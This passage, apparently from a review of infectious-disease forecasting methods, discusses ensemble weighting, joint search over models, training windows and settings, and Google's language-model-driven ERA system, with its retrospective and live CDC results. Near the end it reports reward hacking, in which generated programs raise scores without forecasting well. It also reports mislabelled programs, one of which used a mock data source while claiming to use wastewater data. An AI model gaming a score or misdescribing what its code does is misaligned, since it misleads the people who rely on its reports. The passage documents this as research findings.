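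Limiting the weight of any single model restored much of the lost accuracy in the US case forecasts. In a retrospective test, Ray and colleagues tried maximum weights between 10% and 100%. With ten models, a limit of 10% forces equal weights, which was too strict for both cases and deaths. Limits of 20% or 30% gave the most accurate forecasts of cases, mostly by reducing errors near the peaks of waves. For deaths, any limit of about 30% or more made little difference. The hub applied a limit of 30% from January 2022. The researchers chose this limit using the same waves on which they measured the improvement, so the benefit in a new wave could be smaller.

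## Searching models, settings and windows together

A forecaster who picks a model, then a training window, then hyperparameters can reject a good model too early, as Karami and colleagues' results for Holt's method showed. A joint search scores combinations of all three, so it can find choices that work well only together.

A joint search tries so many combinations that luck has more influence on which one scores best. If noise were independent across combinations, the best-scoring of 2,000 equally good ones would look about 3.4 standard deviations better than average, almost twice the margin for the best of 20. This may be why the automated combination that Albrecht and colleagues tried in Auckland failed. The best-scoring combination also tends to differ from the others in several ways at once, so its score doesn't show which choice helped.

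### How ERA writes and selects programs

Most automated searches choose from a list of models and settings that a person wrote. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's ERA, which instead uses a language model to rewrite the forecasting program itself, so any part of it can change.

For COVID-19, each program contained a list of settings and a function that turned training data into forecasts. The surrounding software ran the function with each setting and used cross-validation to pick one. The training data began on 8 August 2020, but a program could ignore the older weeks or use them differently, so the search also covered the training window. One program combined an "adaptive" model trained on recent data with a "stable" model trained on a longer history.

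The search repeats four steps:

1. It selects one of the programs written so far.
2. It gives the language model the task, that program and its score, and asks for an improved version.
3. It runs the new program and calculates its WIS on the validation weeks.
4. It adds the new program to a tree, as a branch of the one it came from.

Always rewriting the best program could trap the search in a dead end. ERA therefore selects the program with the highest value of

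$$r_u+\frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V_u}.$$

Here $r_u$ is the program's rank and $n$ is the number of programs. A program's visit count, $V_u$, is one plus the number of programs descended from it, and $N$ is the sum of all visit counts. The constant $c$ controls how much the search explores, and Aygün and colleagues set it to 1. The example below uses invented scores and scales the ranks from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best.

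| Program | Rewritten from | WIS | Rank term | Visits | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | A | 31 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| C | B | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| D | B | 33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The search rewrites C next. If seven rewrites in a row score worse than D, C's total falls to 1.06 and D's rises to 1.08, so the search goes back to D.

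In each COVID-19 run, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 2,000 programs. Each program took about 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and 1.2 minutes of computing without a graphics processor. A run therefore used about 26 million tokens and would take 40 hours if the programs ran one after another. Across the paper's tasks, scores stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

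Aygün and colleagues tested whether the tree helped by comparing ERA with the best of many independent attempts by the same language model. On an influenza forecasting task, ERA lowered the WIS from 106.55 to 93.07 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92.39 to 72.70 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores were almost equal (85.03 and 84.56). These scores come from the validation data that guided the search, so they show that the tree finds high-scoring programs faster, but not that those programs forecast new weeks better.

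### The retrospective COVID-19 test

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024/25 season. Each forecast covered the current week and the next three. They ran 14 searches, each starting two weeks after the previous one. Each search selected the program with the best average WIS over six weekly forecast dates, and the researchers then tested it on the next three.

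The average WIS was 26, against 29 for the CDC ensemble, the lead that Bracher and Funk attributed almost entirely to corrected data.

The split between validation and test dates may also have leaked information. In the first search, the last validation date was 9 November 2024 and the first test date was 16 November. A forecast made for 9 November covers four weeks, the last ending on 30 November. If the search scored all four, as the published list of data splits implies, it chose programs partly by how well they predicted weeks that the test forecasts also had to predict. A live forecaster would have had to end the validation period several weeks earlier.

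#### The 14 programs that beat the ensemble

In a second experiment, the researchers started each search run from an idea. Some runs used the short public description of one of eight models in the CDC hub, others used a combination of two of these models, and the rest used proposals from two AI research tools, Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist. Of about 50 programs produced, 14 had a lower WIS than the CDC ensemble. Ten of these were hybrids of two hub models, three came from the AI tools' proposals, and one was a new version of a single hub model.

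The best program combined a model that projects the reproduction number forward with one that uses admissions from the same time of year in earlier years. Its WIS was 11.63, against 12.85 for the ensemble. The most common winners were hybrids that included this seasonal model or a simple autoregression shared by all states.

However, these scores come from only three forecast dates (5, 12 and 19 April 2025), which cover at most six different weeks of admissions. With about 50 programs, a few could easily have beaten the ensemble by luck over such a short period. Luck is a less likely explanation for the best program's result, because that program had also ranked second on the validation dates. On the same April dates, the programs from the season-long experiment had a WIS of 14.39, 12% worse than the ensemble's.

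### The live test in 2025–26

*Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a commentary by a forecaster at the University of Virginia, called for a live test of ERA. It pointed out that models that did well on past data had often failed in real time, when reports arrive late, incomplete or wrong.

Google began submitting influenza forecasts to CDC in November 2025, according to Google Research (2026), and joined the COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) hubs late that year. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system wrote a varied set of models for each virus, which the team combined into an ensemble. Over the season, this ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles, even for RSV, which had little past data.

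Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy of any group for all three viruses. On their scale, each CDC ensemble has a relative WIS of 1, so Google's scores were below 1. Martinson and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "matched or outperformed", which suggests that the lead was not large everywhere.

The live test is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one, because a live forecast cannot use later corrections. But it covers only one season, and the evaluation was not fully independent. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, was a consultant on the project and co-wrote the paper. RSV had no public leaderboard when Google Research described the results in April 2026, and the claim of strong performance on RSV was based on Google's own analysis.

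For influenza, the comparison may slightly understate Google's lead, because the CDC ensemble included Google's own model, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026).

The retrospective and live tests both covered hospital admissions in US states, so they don't show how well the method would forecast cases, or a new disease with no earlier seasons to learn from.

### Structure, tuning or data handling

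Aygün and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain in COVID-19 forecasts came from new model structure and how much from tuning or data handling. One way to do this would be to tune the original hub models with the same computing budget and data. They ran a similar check only on a genetics problem, combining measurements of single cells from different laboratories. ERA's programs beat existing methods even after the researchers had tuned those methods, but the tuning was light, with five trials for each setting, while ERA wrote 500 programs per run.

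ERA's new versions of the eight COVID-19 hub models kept each model's basic idea but could change the details. Six beat the original submissions. Better tuning may have helped, but ERA also had the advantage of corrected data, while the originals were live forecasts. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original models had used.

In April 2025, the best hybrid had a WIS 19% lower than the programs that ERA had written without a suggested method. Both used the same corrected data, so data revisions are unlikely to explain the difference. This suggests that the starting idea mattered, but the 19% probably overstates its effect because it comes from the best of about 50 programs. The hybrids as a group provide weaker evidence. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined, but a hybrid no better than its two parents would still come first about a third of the time, or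 in eight or nine cases out of 26.

Martinson and colleagues highlight two ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a system). In the first, they found that scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing what its designers wanted. On the ordinary scale, a program may improve its score more by fitting a few large states and peak weeks than by forecasting well in general.

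The other ablation concerned an automated judge that checks whether a program implements the theory it is supposed to. When Aygün and colleagues inspected programs manually, they found one that was supposed to use a neural network linking the states but was actually an autoregression built from decision trees. Another was supposed to use wastewater data but contained a mock data source. The judge is useful because comparing such programs by their labels would reveal little about which model structures work.

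Combining models probably also explains part of the live result. Google entered an ensemble of many programs, and an ensemble usually beats most of its members even if none of them is new. Without scores for the individual programs, the live result does not show that ERA can write a single model better than the best human-written one.

### A working order for a team with limited time

Aygün and colleagues have published a version of ERA's code, so a team with enough computing time could try its own search. A smaller team can get some of the benefit by making the choices in a sensible order. Suppose it has 30 past forecast dates, with the data as they stood on each date. It could use the first 20 to make its choices, leaving out any validation outcomes not yet known when the test period began, and keep the last 10 for a final test.

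The team should begin by scoring a last-value forecast with prediction intervals, because many influenza models have failed to beat this kind of baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025), a model that fits a smooth curve to admissions had a worse WIS on live influenza forecasts than a naive forecast did (30 against 22.3). If the baseline is already accurate enough for the decision at hand, such as how many nurses to schedule, the team can stop here.

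**2. The team should add four to six simple models.** These might include exponential smoothing, an autoregression fitted to all regions together, a model based on the reproduction number and, for a seasonal disease, an average of past years. The number comes from Becker and colleagues' work on ensemble size, which found no clear benefit from mixing model families. Choosing different families is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, but it makes the models less likely to all fail for the same reason. The team should stop adding models once another no longer improves the median forecast on the validation dates. It should not reject any model yet, because a poor score may be due to the training window.

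**3. The team can try two or three windows for each model.** Experiments clearly show that the best window depends on the model, but which lengths to try is a matter of judgement. Doubling the length each time is efficient, so for daily counts and a simple trend model, the team might try two, four and eight weeks. If the best length lies within that range, one of the three will be within a factor of about 1.4 of it. In the earlier straight-line example, the error in the growth rate would then be at most about 20% higher than with the best window.

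If the longest or shortest window performs best, the team should try one more length in that direction. It can stop when a middle length performs best, or when the best window differs between the first and second halves of the validation period, which suggests that the differences between windows are mostly noise. It should then drop any model that does not beat the baseline with any window.

**4. The surviving pairs of model and window are tuned lightly.** About 15 settings per model is a reasonable limit, though no study has established the best number. Leaving tuning until this step follows Zhao and colleagues' ranking, which is limited evidence, but it also greatly reduces the number of tests. With five models, three windows and 15 settings, a full grid has 225 combinations. Testing the 15 pairs first and then tuning the three survivors takes 60 tests.

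This order can miss a setting that works only with a rejected window. It also puts models with poor defaults, such as DeepAR in Auckland, at a disadvantage, so the team should briefly tune a neural network before rejecting it. To decide when to stop, the team can choose settings on the first half of the validation dates and compare them with the defaults on the second half. If the tuned settings are no better there, the team should keep the defaults.

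Fifth, the team should take the unweighted median of the remaining models' forecasts at each quantile. Only the baseline step has better evidence. Hines and colleagues found that CDC's influenza ensemble was among the top forecasts in every season they studied. When Karami and colleagues compared 19 methods in 12 tests on US COVID-19 data, the best ensembles with changing weights were only modestly more accurate than an unweighted one.

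The team should now score the median forecast on the 10 reserved dates. If it does not beat the baseline, the team should publish the baseline and look for the fault. If it does, the team can start using it for live forecasts, even if one of the individual models scored slightly better, because 10 dates are too few to be confident in a small difference. The team should not adjust the models to improve their scores on these dates.
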